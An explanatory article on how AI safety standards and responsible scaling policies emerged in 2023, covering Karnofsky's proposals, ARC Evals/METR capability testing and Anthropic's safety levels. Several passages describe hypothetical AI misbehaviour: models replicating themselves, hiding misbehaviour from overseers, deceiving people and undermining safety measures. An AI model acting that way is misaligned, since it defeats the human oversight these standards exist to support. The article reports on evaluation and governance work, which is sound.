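# AI safety standards in 2023: what they were for, who drafted them, and how they relate to model testing and regulation

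## What an AI safety standard is, and how the work began in 2023

An AI safety standard is a written expectation about how developers must test, protect or hold back an AI system, specific enough that someone can check whether a developer has met it. Makers of electrical appliances, aircraft software and drugs have worked to similar standards for decades. At the start of 2023, hardly any existed for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Over that year, researchers, philanthropic funders, AI companies and governments began to draft them. Many drafters feared that a future model could help someone build a biological weapon, or could act on its own in ways its makers could not stop.

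Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was one of the people who turned to this work. Open Philanthropy had been one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction since 2015, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*. On 23 February 2023, Karnofsky announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he would step away for about three months, starting 8 March, to explore working directly on AI safety. He meant to try safety standards first.

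### What Karnofsky proposed

Karnofsky defined the standards as "documented expectations" that AI labs would not build and deploy systems that "pose too much risk to the world". Companies would enforce the standards on themselves at first, and governments might enforce them later. Risk would be assessed through a "systematic evaluation regime".

The expectations had to be written down because outsiders cannot hold a company to a private intention. They covered building models as well as deploying them, which goes further than most product safety rules, which govern what a maker sells. In an interview published in July 2023 by 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, Karnofsky explained that if one model showed initial signs of danger, the developer would not train a bigger one. The phrase "too much risk" left the hardest question open, because it came with no number and no indication of who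 would set one.

Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog post *What AI companies can do today to help*, published three days before the announcement, sketched how self-regulation could lead to law. Leading companies would first commit not to build or deploy a system unless they could convincingly demonstrate that it was safe. Newer companies would feel soft pressure to do the same, since refusing would put off recruits and investors. Governments would eventually write similar principles into regulations and enforceable treaties. They could then watch for projects that used huge amounts of computing power without volunteering information about their safety, and respond with anything from threatened sanctions to military attack.

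The same post has a template for a standard. The main work was filling in its two blanks: an ability that would mark a system as dangerous, and the safety and security measures the company would take if it observed that ability. Karnofsky also thought company commitments about when to stop building more powerful models should generally be non-binding, because nobody could predict the future in enough detail to write good binding ones.

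He wanted standards "both protective and practical" enough for major labs to sign. These two aims are in tension. A strict standard protects nobody if no lab accepts it, but relaxing it until every lab does may leave very little protection.

Within a day of the announcement, a commenter named Ofer raised an objection that has persisted since. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is president and co-founder of Anthropic, which the standards would cover. Ofer asked how Karnofsky would handle the conflict of interest, and warned that companies could easily end up with self-regulation designed mostly to look helpful and so prevent government intervention. Karnofsky answered in March that he would disclose the conflict in meetings, that his wife had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity (though not in a legally binding way), and that he might limit himself to giving advice or leave the area.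 He added that employees of AI companies had a more direct conflict than his, and that nobody could sensibly exclude them from the discussion.

Karnofsky, who had set out to advise on standards for the whole AI industry, became Open Philanthropy's Director of AI Strategy in July 2023 instead of returning to run the organization (Karnofsky, 2023, *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*). In April 2024 he left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He planned to study which AI capabilities might raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to catch early warning signs of them, and what protections they would require (Berger, 2024, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*). That December, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued for releasing risk-management practices early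 and improving them in use, as companies do with AI products. He joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he worked there on the company's responsible scaling policy, which links what its models can do to the protections they need.

### Evaluation, standard, audit and regulation

People often use "safety standards" to mean any of four different things. An evaluation measures what a system can do or how it behaves. A standard specifies which action each result calls for. An audit is a check by someone outside the developer on whether the developer took that action. A regulation is a government rule that attaches legal consequences to taking the action or failing to take it.

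Hair dryers have been through all four. A plugged-in dryer that falls into a bath can electrocute the person who reaches for it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) counted 110 such deaths from 1980 to 1986, or 15.7 a year (*Substantial Product Hazard List*, 2011).

- Evaluation: a tester immerses a plugged-in dryer in water and measures whether the current cuts out in time. The result by itself obliges nobody to do anything.
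- Standard: Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private body that writes safety standards and certifies products, revised its standard UL 859 so that from October 1987 a dryer had to protect its user when plugged in and switched off. From January 1991 the same held for a dryer that was switched on.
- Audit: UL and another certifier, Intertek, publish directories of suppliers whose dryers comply. Around 2010 UL listed 16 suppliers under UL 859 and Intertek a further 42.
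- Regulation: in 2011 the CPSC ruled that any hand-supported dryer without the protection is a "substantial product hazard". Officials must refuse such a dryer at the border, as CPSC's *Hand Supported Hair Dryers* explains.

The CPSC adopted the relevant sections of the UL standards by naming them in its rule, and wrote no technical requirements of its own. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference.

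Deaths fell to 9.75 a year after the 1987 change, to 1.71 a year between 1991 and 1997, and to 0.3 a year over the following decade. Some of the fall might have come from safer wiring in homes. *The impact of immersion protection requirements on hair dryer electrocutions* (2012) allowed for this and for the number of dryers in use, and still put the reduction in the death rate at 96.6%, or about 280 lives saved by 2007. All of this happened before the CPSC issued its regulation, by which time it estimated that more than 95% of dryers on sale already complied.

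This is about as good a case for voluntary standards as one could find, and it went well for fairly specific reasons. The statute let the CPSC use this kind of rule only where the safety feature was readily observable, a voluntary standard covered it, the standard had worked, and most products already complied. A shopper or a customs officer can see the large block-shaped plug that holds the circuit breaker. Deaths were also frequent enough that drafters could see from the yearly count, within a few years, that the 1987 version did not go far enough. A frontier model has no safety feature that people can check by looking, and the harms that worried people in 2023 were rare catastrophes, so drafters have no yearly count to learn from.

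Evaluations, the AI counterpart of the immersion test, already existed in early 2023. ARC Evals, a small nonprofit team that tested models for dangerous abilities, had examined whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could make copies of itself and keep them running. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the team concluded GPT-4 could not, as far as they could tell. The field still lacked an agreed document setting out what a developer would have to do if a model did have this ability, an auditor to check that the developer had done it, and a law to penalise a developer that had not.

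The word "audit" is especially confusing here. Karnofsky, like many others, used "auditor" in that interview for an outsider who finds out whether a model has dangerous capabilities. That is a different job from checking whether the company kept to its standard. One organisation can do several of these jobs, as UL does when it both writes a standard and certifies products against it. Not every check comes from an outsider. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets federal policy on the use of standards, counts a supplier's own declaration as a form of "conformity assessment", alongside third-party certification, in its revised policy (OMB 2020).

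Professionals who write standards use the word more narrowly. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, formally defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A policy that one AI company writes for itself meets neither condition in the quoted phrase. The definition in OMB's *Circular No. A-119 Revised* (2017) is looser and is based on the common and repeated use of rules or guidelines for products and processes. Karnofsky's usage is closer to that one, and most of the people who worked on frontier models in 2023 used the word the same way. The difference matters because a body like ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, can reasonably reply that a company policy is not a standard.

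A standard and a regulation can have exactly the same content. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, the glossary of the Croatian standards body HZN, classes both as types of "normative document". They differ in the authority behind the text, which is why the hair-dryer requirement could pass from UL's standard into federal law without a change of wording. OMB strongly prefers voluntary consensus standards to standards that agencies write for themselves. People who draft a voluntary standard may therefore be writing text that later becomes law.

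### Process, performance and measurement

Standards also differ in what they govern. The circular's definition covers management practices, performance and test methods, which correspond to three kinds of standard that people debating AI often failed to distinguish.

A performance standard specifies the result a product must achieve and lets the manufacturer decide how to achieve it. For example, UL 859 requires hair dryers to reduce the risk of shock when immersed, and manufacturers have met this requirement with three types of circuit interrupter. US policy favours performance criteria over design criteria where appropriate. A performance standard for AI might require that expert attackers fail to get weapons instructions out of a model within a fixed number of hours.

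A process standard covers how an organisation works, including who assesses risks, who signs off and what records it keeps. In the discussion under Karnofsky's announcement, Nicholas Weininger recommended looking at DO-178C, the standard for avionics software, especially its Level A, which applies where a bug could crash the plane. DO-178C mostly covers how engineers plan, review and verify their code. Process standards suit products that nobody can test exhaustively once they are finished, such as flight software and AI models. However, a firm can follow every procedure and still ship something dangerous.

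A measurement standard sets out how to test a product so that two laboratories get the same result. AI needed such standards in 2023 because, as Karnofsky explained to 80,000 Hours, what a model appears able to do depends on how testers prompt it, which tools they connect to it, and whether they fine-tune it (train it a little further on the tasks it fails). ARC Evals had not yet tried fine-tuning in its test of GPT-4. Without an agreed method, a finding that a model cannot copy itself shows little more than that one team did not get it to do so with the time and access it had.

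A performance standard depends on the quality of the measurements behind it, and this seems to have changed Karnofsky's plan. He went on leave hoping to help develop standards that labs would sign. By July he had concluded that the field was not ready for a very prescriptive standard, the kind that tells farms exactly how to treat their animals. Nobody could yet say how much bigger a new model had to be before it needed new tests. He thought it might be better to start by asking each company to outline which tests it would run, when it would run them, and how it would know that further scaling had become too dangerous. Anthropic published a policy along those lines two months later.

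### Why the work began when it did

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, six days after Karnofsky's leave began. ChatGPT gave anyone with a browser access to a capable general-purpose model, and GPT-4 was clearly stronger less than four months later. The releases made people who were already concerned about powerful AI more worried, and led others who had treated it as a problem for a later decade to reconsider. In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) within ten years at 10% or more, though he did not think it more likely than not. He also had the impression that standards often take a very long time to develop, which would make even a modest chance of transformative AI within a decade a reason to begin work on them.

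The other reason was that the companies seemed willing. Karnofsky's announcement mentioned "significant interest from some AI labs" in regulating themselves. In May, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several nonprofits published a joint framework for testing models for extreme risks. Fortune (2023) suggested that the framework could become the basis for an industry-wide effort and guide regulators. It also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for a government agency to oversee such models and that Microsoft had just backed the idea. The companies were probably acting partly from conscience and partly to get ahead of regulation, though it is hard to tell from outside. Karnofsky acknowledged in a footnote that companies might act responsibly for publicity and recruitment. He considered this fairly good news, since it meant that enough people cared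 about AI risk for responsible conduct to benefit the companies.

The main events of 2023 were these:

- 26 January: the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.
- 23 February: Karnofsky announces his leave.
- 14 March: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
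- 25 May: researchers from three leading labs and several nonprofits publish their joint framework for testing.
- 21 July: seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- 19 September: Anthropic adopts its first responsible scaling policy, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).
- 26 September: ARC Evals publishes its general case for such policies.
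- 30 October: President Biden signs an executive order on AI that gives NIST and other agencies new work on testing and guidelines.
- 1–2 November: the United Kingdom hosts the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- 8 December: negotiators for the European Union reach political agreement on the AI Act.
- 18 December: OpenAI publishes a draft of its own policy, the Preparedness Framework.

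By then at least five kinds of drafter were at work, mostly on different parts of the problem.

| Drafters | Examples | What they were drafting in 2023 | Main kind of standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | ARC Evals | Tests for self-copying, and early proposals for what a dangerous model requires | Measurement, some performance |
| Companies | Anthropic, OpenAI | Policies that tie a model's abilities to protections | Performance and process |
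| Standards bodies | ISO and IEC; CEN-CENELEC in Europe | A management standard for organisations that use or build AI, and standards to support the EU's AI Act | Mostly process |
| Government agencies | NIST | A voluntary risk-management framework | Process |
| Academics | University and think-tank researchers, often with co-authors from the labs | Proposals for testing regimes and for licensing frontier models | All three, in outline |

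The organisations with formal authority to write standards mostly wrote about process. Karnofsky had started by asking which abilities make a model too dangerous to build or release, and that question was left largely to a small nonprofit and the companies themselves.

### Where people disagreed

People held four views of this effort in 2023. Karnofsky and ARC Evals wanted companies to adopt standards first, so that practices could develop quickly and lawmakers could later build on what worked. Others put more trust in the recognised standards bodies, whose consensus procedures include people from outside the industry and whose documents regulators already know how to adopt. Supporters of government standards, some of whom wanted a licence for every frontier model, doubted that competing companies would restrain themselves for long. Some critics thought standards were the wrong priority,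 either because only a pause would be enough or because a standard might make a reckless race look responsible.

Much of the disagreement is about four questions on which evidence has since emerged. The first is whether tests can show when a model has become dangerous, which matters to anyone who wants to tie protections to a model's abilities. The second is whether companies keep the standards they write for themselves once doing so becomes expensive. The third is whether voluntary standards lead to binding rules, as they did for hair dryers, or give governments a reason to delay them. The fourth is who should write the standards and check that developers meet them, given that most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

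## The case for standards that companies adopt first

Karnofsky came to standards through what he called the deployment problem. It arises when an AI company has good reason to think it could build an extraordinarily powerful system within a year but cannot tell whether the system would be safe. Hurrying might cause a global catastrophe, but if the company waits, a less careful competitor might build the system first and cause the catastrophe anyway. Karnofsky compared this to a race through a minefield in which any one mine could threaten all the runners.

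Watching how an AI system behaves would not settle whether it is safe, because training it to stop misbehaving might work or might teach it to hide its misbehaviour until people can no longer stop it. Karnofsky expected trouble even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort to build than a dangerous one, because so many developers could decide to skip the extra effort.

He did not conclude that careful companies should drop out, because the careless ones would then have the strongest systems. He hoped that careful developers would together stay strong enough to keep the others in check. Two careful companies can still race each other if each doubts the other's caution. A standard that both accept reduces that doubt, provided someone checks that they follow it.

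Karnofsky had imagined such a checker in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, which assumes that very powerful AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. A neutral body would track the leading AI projects, censure dangerous ones and, if it could, shut them down. It might be a private nonprofit that companies let in voluntarily, or an international agency backed by a treaty. Its main asset would be a reputation for good judgement, so that governments would normally follow its recommendations. Karnofsky suggested that big suppliers of computing power might also favour the developers it endorsed.

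### Why competing companies might agree

Beth Barnes, who ran ARC Evals, described in 2023 how companies might come to accept such a standard. If someone builds an AI system that threatens everybody, she argued, they probably did not mean to. They may have wrongly thought the system was safe, or they may have known it was risky and gone ahead because they expected somebody else to do something just as dangerous.

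A trusted test would deal with the mistaken belief. Barnes wanted someone to be responsible for asking how each new generation of models could cause a catastrophe, which abilities that would require, and whether the models had them. As long as a model lacks one of the abilities needed for a particular route to catastrophe, its developer can rule out that route. If the model has all of them, the developer can no longer honestly say there is nothing to worry about.

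The same test can also reduce the pressure from rivals. If a competitor promises to put particular protections in place before going further when a model passes a particular test, a company learns much more than it would from a promise to be careful. When all the leading companies have made that specific promise, each has less reason to rush for fear of the others.

Barnes thought any reasonable person would accept a rule that stopped them from building something that would kill everyone. In her view, companies hesitate because a crude test might stop them from building something harmless, or because they do not trust the auditor. Better tests therefore make companies more willing to sign a standard. The promise is also easier to make because it is conditional. Much of the disagreement between AI companies and their critics was about what would happen and when, and an executive who thinks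 dangerous abilities are decades away gives up little by promising to act if they appear.

Barnes's argument explains why companies would sign a conditional standard better than it explains why they would keep to one. A company that signs because it expects never to have to act has not agreed to very much. It finds out how hard the promise is to keep only when a model reaches the threshold, and by then it may have spent heavily on that model and its competitors may be close behind.

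She did not claim to be sure that labs would sign. Part of the attraction was that drafters could write a standard they thought any reasonable lab ought to accept, press for it, and see what happened. A refusal would at least show how hard agreement would be. She also expected the danger to become harder to dismiss as people became able to describe it more concretely.

She was not very worried about the cost of testing, since a company spending hundreds of millions on a training run can spare a few percent to find out whether the result is dangerous. She was more concerned that ARC Evals's tests relied on human judgement at several points. That is a more serious problem in a standard than in research, because an auditor who dislikes a company could fail it. She proposed writing down the auditor's procedure in as much detail as possible, though she thought some discretion would always remain.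 Even if all this worked, she hoped to gain only about a year. That year would be valuable because researchers could use it to study very capable models and get those models to help make their successors safe.

Karnofsky added a commercial argument in a July 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He predicted that a good testing regime would give companies a huge financial reason to make their systems safe and to show that they had. He pointed to drug companies, which have become very good at running clinical trials and documenting safety because they can't sell drugs otherwise. The comparison somewhat overstates the pressure that voluntary standards create. A drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration, while an AI company that fails its own test can still sell the model unless customers,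 staff or investors object.

Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, asked about companies that would not join. He said Meta's AI leadership seemed much less worried than that of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, and the least worried lab might pull ahead of the others. Karnofsky thought this was a real risk. He hoped that AI companies that held out would come to look reckless, much as companies that resisted farm animal welfare campaigns looked more and more callous as others gave in. Even if the others never joined and the leading labs dropped the standard after a few years, he thought those labs would have worked under better incentives in the meantime.

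### From one draft standard to a policy for each company

ARC Evals initially thought of writing the standard itself. It was a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit led by the researcher Paul Christiano, and both Christiano and Karnofsky advised it. On its early homepage, ARC Evals proposed that a model able to replicate autonomously would trigger extra requirements. Autonomous replication meant surviving on a rented server, obtaining money and computing power, and using them to make more copies of itself. Under the draft, a developer whose model could do this would have to meet three requirements:

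- Security: protect the model well against theft.
- Monitoring: watch the model closely enough to notice unintended actions quickly and deal with them.
- Alignment: make sure that the model consistently does what its users and developers intend, with little risk that it deceives or manipulates people.

ARC Evals might certify companies that showed their commitment to such standards, roughly as UL certifies hair dryers. But the team had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative, and it was not sure whether it would set standards at all. It was more certain that if a system carried a significant risk of global catastrophe, the company developing it should not decide alone whether to build or release it.

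The draft let a developer make what ARC Evals called a safety argument, a simple claim that people can check and that makes catastrophe unlikely. One example was "This model cannot replicate." If that stopped being true, the developer would need another argument, for instance that strong security kept the model confined to a few harmless actions. In Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes described the resulting rule, that a lab should scale up a model more capable than GPT-4 only if careful tests had put it below the replication threshold or the lab could disclose some other safety argument. Even then, the lab should move in fairly small steps and check at each one, instead of multiplying the training compute by 100 at once.

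By September 2023, ARC Evals had turned to helping each company write its own policy. This was consistent with Karnofsky's conclusion in July that the field was not ready for a prescriptive standard. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which ARC Evals published on 26 September, describes the new approach in general terms. "Scaling" here means raising the capabilities of AI systems by any route, including better tools and training methods as well as more computing power. ARC Evals had announced on 19 September that it would become an independent organisation, and it took the name METR on 4 December.

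On this account, a good policy has five parts. *Limits* are the specific test results that would show that further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe. *Protections* are the measures the developer needs to contain the risk up to those limits. *Evaluation* covers the procedures for catching early warning signs in time. *Response* is a commitment to pause if a model exceeds the limits and the developer cannot quickly improve its protections, and to handle any dangerous model it already has with enough caution. *Accountability* covers how outsiders can verify and criticise all this, and how the company avoids changing the policy hastily or in secret.

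METR illustrated the idea with biological weapons. A future model might be able to guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory procedures in detail, providing expertise that now takes years to acquire. A developer with such a model would need to prevent all users, including its own staff, from getting this help. It would also need to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model.

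These two protections matter at different stages. A developer that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even internally, but it can keep the model in secure storage. A developer that cannot prevent theft has a problem as soon as the model exists, because a thief can run it without the developer's filters. The developer should secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with that ability until its security is good enough. The proposal covered training as well as release because a rule about products alone would let a company build a model it could not protect.

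METR thought existing protections would be far from adequate for some abilities. If a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and thereby quickly lead to a model that might, adequate protection could require basic scientific advances whose timing nobody could predict. A policy might then commit its developer to pause indefinitely.

METR hoped the approach would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Development would stop only if dangerous abilities appeared, and it would resume once protections caught up. Both groups could accept this rule without first agreeing on whether or when such abilities would appear. But they would have to agree that the tests were good enough, and METR acknowledged that it was uncertain whether they would be. The science was very new, and nobody could be sure of building tests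 that reliably caught early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

### The escape clause

A company that commits to limits on scaling may compete with developers that have made no such commitment. METR therefore suggested that developers write some flexibility into their policies. A developer might keep scaling past its own limits if it believed that other developers' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted every other way to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation.

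METR set conditions for using the clause. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to say that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe, and keep working with governments on limits that would bind every developer, including itself.

Karnofsky had suggested a looser version in the interview with Wiblin and Harris. A standard could allow a company to train or deploy a dangerous system if it could show that someone else was about to, perhaps even when a competitor had come within a factor of ten. Wiblin objected that the most reckless company could then lead all the others into danger. Karnofsky asked what the alternative was. He found it hard to see how the standard could do harm if careful companies had to wait until a rival caught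 up with them, although the world would still be frightening. Letting them move sooner might speed up AI development a little.

The deployment problem is a reason to include an escape clause, since Karnofsky feared that careful developers would fall behind. But the clause also brings back much of the problem, because the developer decides for itself when its rivals have become too dangerous and has strong commercial reasons to decide that they have. METR's answer was to make the clause very embarrassing to use. A chief executive would have to tell staff and officials that the company was building something unsafe, which few would do lightly. This deters misuse only if companies that adopt the clause also adopt the requirement to make this admission.

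### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic drafted its policy with help from ARC Evals and published it a week before METR's general account. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, said he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months and written several drafts from scratch, while another co-founder had spent half of theirs.

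The policy dealt only with catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each level added to the requirements of the one below.

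| Level | What a model at this level can do | What Anthropic must do to train or keep it | What Anthropic must do to use or release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could plausibly lead to catastrophe; for example, a chess program or a language model from 2018 | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful; Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, here | Guard against opportunistic attackers; test for signs of ASL-3 | Publish the model's limitations, restrict harmful uses, train it to refuse, detect misuse |
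| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows low-level autonomy | Make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states; define ASL-4 | Pass intensive tests by expert attackers; monitor all use; fix weaknesses fast |
| ASL-4 (early guess only) | Is the main source of a major national security risk, can replicate in the real world, or greatly boosts AI research | Make theft prohibitively costly even for states | Show positively that the model will not undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe |

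Anthropic pointed out that the highest biosafety levels apply to germs that already exist, whereas nobody had built an ASL-3 or ASL-4 model. It therefore defined only the current level and the next one, and promised to define each further level before training models that reached the one below it. It expected its guess about ASL-4 to change a lot.

A model counted as ASL-3 if it had the dangerous ability straight away, or if someone could bring the ability out with further work costing less than 1% of the original training. A model whose safety training made it refuse to discuss pathogens could still qualify, because someone who stole it could almost certainly train the refusals away within that budget.

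Anthropic set a numerical threshold for autonomy. Testers would give the model tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, such as building a simple computer worm or secretly altering an open-source language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold if it passed half the tasks. The policy listed five placeholder tasks, so a model that passed three would have crossed it. Anthropic had not yet set a numerical threshold for biological and other weapons. The test was whether access to the model "substantially" increased the risk, and Anthropic was still working out with outside experts what that meant. It admitted to basic disagreement about which threats mattered and how much extra risk was too much.

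In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano put the chance that the published threshold was low enough to trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%, though he called the tests extremely rough. His confidence makes most sense for the autonomy threshold, which outsiders could at least read and dispute.

Anthropic could release an ASL-3 model only if world-class experts failed to get seriously dangerous help from it after at least many dozens of hours of trying on each subject. They would test the model as users would encounter it, with its safeguards on. This is a much stronger commitment than a promise to run such tests, because the model can fail them and the company can release it anyway. Amodei told the summit that meeting this requirement would take research breakthroughs. The same tests applied to every form of release, and Anthropic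 conceded that a model might be unable to pass if its weights were public, so in practice the policy came close to ruling out open release for ASL-3 models.

The policy also addressed rivals, and was stricter than METR's clause. Anthropic measured risk against a world without other advanced AI systems, so if a competitor released a model that could help make a weapon, Anthropic could not argue that its own model added nothing new. Anthropic explained in a footnote that companies would otherwise race to the bottom. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then imagine loosening its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments and making its case as publicly as possible. By version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic had added an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

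Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also had to publish the change before acting on it. A Responsible Scaling Officer would report to the board and the Trust every quarter, noting any failures to carry out the policy. Anthropic also committed to planning its finances so that it could afford a pause.

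These rules made a quiet or impulsive change difficult, but the company could still weaken its own limits. The policy gave the Trust a right to be consulted but no veto. Christiano considered board approval much better than nothing but said effective independent oversight would be better. He also noted that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out what kind of audit would let outsiders trust Anthropic's security. The policy already required external reviews of security, and its early guess at the ASL-4 requirements added external audits of the other safety measures.

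### How the policy would stop a training run

Anthropic committed to testing a model for the next level's abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train the model without improvements in training methods. A run that uses ten times the computing power of the last one, with methods three times as efficient, therefore counts as 30 times larger.

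For example, a company plans a training run that will use 30 times the effective compute of its previous model, which showed no warning signs. Checks at every fourfold increase fall at 4 and 16 times the previous model's effective compute. At the first check, the new model passes one of the five autonomy tasks, and training continues. At the second, it passes three and crosses the ASL-3 threshold, with a little over half the planned run complete.

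If ASL-3 security were already in place and ASL-4 defined, Anthropic would switch on the extra measures and carry on. Suppose instead that the security work is several months behind. Training must pause while Anthropic finds out how dangerous the model really is, and what follows depends on the finding:

- The test was too cautious, and the model is not close to ASL-3 risk. Anthropic designs better tests, updates the policy with the board's approval, and resumes training.
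- The model is close to ASL-3 risk. Training stays paused until Anthropic has defined the next level and put the required security in place.
- The model has already gone past the real danger point. Anthropic locks down the weights at once, and a group including the chief executive and the head of information security decides whether to delete them. A review then has to work out how the tests let this happen.

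The last case should be rare, because Anthropic built in a margin. It intended the tests to trigger a sixfold rise in effective compute before the model became as dangerous as the level describes. In the example, the clean result at 4 implies that the warning point is above 4, so the real danger starts somewhere above 24, and a model paused at 16 has not reached it. If Anthropic had skipped the second check and trained straight through to 30, it could have passed that point. More generally, checking at least once every fourfold rise shows that a model has passed the warning point before it uses up the sixfold margin.

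This calculation depends on six being the right number. Anthropic said it had "aimed" for a buffer of that size, and that nobody could yet set a firm upper limit on what a generative model can do. If testers miss an ability because they prompt the model badly, the margin shrinks without anyone noticing. Models can also become more capable after training, as people find better tools and techniques for using them, so the policy required further tests every three months. If a test showed that Anthropic had underestimated a model already on sale, the company would stop supplying it to new customers and check whether existing uses were safe.

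A pause of this kind would be expensive, because the company would have an unfinished model it could not use while a competitor might be finishing one. Existing customers would keep their current models. When Anthropic announced the policy, it argued that the prospect of resuming development would push it to solve the safety problem. It also hoped that if other leading labs adopted similar rules, the competition between them would become a "race to the top". Amodei told the summit that teams working on security and misuse had already needed to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. That is some evidence that the policy changed what the company did before any model crossed a threshold.

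### What governments were meant to do with it

Barnes saw company standards as a way to give lawmakers a ready-made basis for regulation. AI researchers who understood the danger would write the standard, a few friendly labs would adopt it, and by the time politicians wanted to act, there would be working tests and people who knew how to run them. It would then be simple to ask the government to make the standard compulsory. She thought officials would be glad to use work that others had already done, and that the resulting law would be more likely to address the most important dangers. Karnofsky expected governments to hire from the same pool of testers and auditors.

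METR gave a rough timetable in which more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, while the companies learned from trying to follow their own. Eventually regulators could start from practices that had already been tested, though METR expected the public to want more safety than companies had imposed on themselves. OpenAI published its draft less than three months later, so the first step came more or less on time.

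METR edited its post on 26 October 2023 to say that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for law, "now or in the future". Some readers had taken it to be offering company policies as a replacement for regulation. They also worried that it was presenting conditional pauses as a good alternative to an immediate global pause. Karnofsky's *We're not ready* (2023) responded to people asking where he stood on that question. Amodei, speaking to ministers a few days later, called responsible scaling policies a prototype for regulation. He wanted governments to take the best parts of several companies' policies and build testing and auditing regimes around them, rather than copy Anthropic's text into law.

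Christiano was more open than most about how much risk would remain. He thought very good policies, properly carried out, might cut the risk by a factor of ten. But he accepted that a private company imposing a 1% risk of extinction could hardly call itself responsible, and he was unsure whether "responsible scaling" was the right name. He also thought that voluntary commitments would probably never cover every developer, and that a sufficiently competent government would regulate immediately.

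He supported company policies because he believed they would make such regulation easier by showing officials what was feasible and making serious precautions seem legitimate. In the settings where he had argued for these policies, the likely alternative also seemed to be less action. He said he would have significant reservations about them if he thought they made regulation harder.

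## The case for standards written by recognised standards bodies

ARC Evals and Anthropic hoped that company policies would show lawmakers which precautions were feasible. Other people who worried about AI thought lawmakers should start from institutions that already write safety standards. The engineers who write standards for medical devices, cars and nuclear plants have learned over decades to list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe each failure would be, and record who accepted the remaining risk. An AI company that writes its own policy from scratch may miss most of what those engineers have learned.

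Standards from recognised standards bodies are also harder to change than company policies. A board can rewrite its company's policy at its next meeting, but changing an international standard takes agreement among many countries. Governments know how to adopt these bodies' documents, and accredited auditors already check companies against them. World trade rules push countries to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a text that ISO's members agree on can reach countries that would not copy an American company's policy.

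### How a formal standard is made

ISO writes AI standards together with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), through a joint committee called SC 42. The equivalent European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up their own AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. The members of all these organisations are national bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. A new standard usually goes through six steps:

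1. Proposal: a national body or a committee proposes a standard, and the members vote on whether to start. At ISO, several countries must also promise to supply experts.
2. Working draft: a small group of experts writes the text.
3. Committee draft: the national bodies on the committee comment, and the experts revise the text until the committee reaches consensus.
4. Enquiry: all the national bodies vote on the draft and send comments.
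5. Final vote: the members approve or reject a text that they can no longer change much. They can skip this step if the enquiry went well.
6. Publication.

Consensus here means that no important group keeps up serious opposition, even if some participants disagree. At ISO, a draft passes its enquiry if two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. CEN and CENELEC give larger countries' votes more weight. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that countries have 12 weeks to vote and comment in a European enquiry, and that 17 partner and liaison organisations may also comment.

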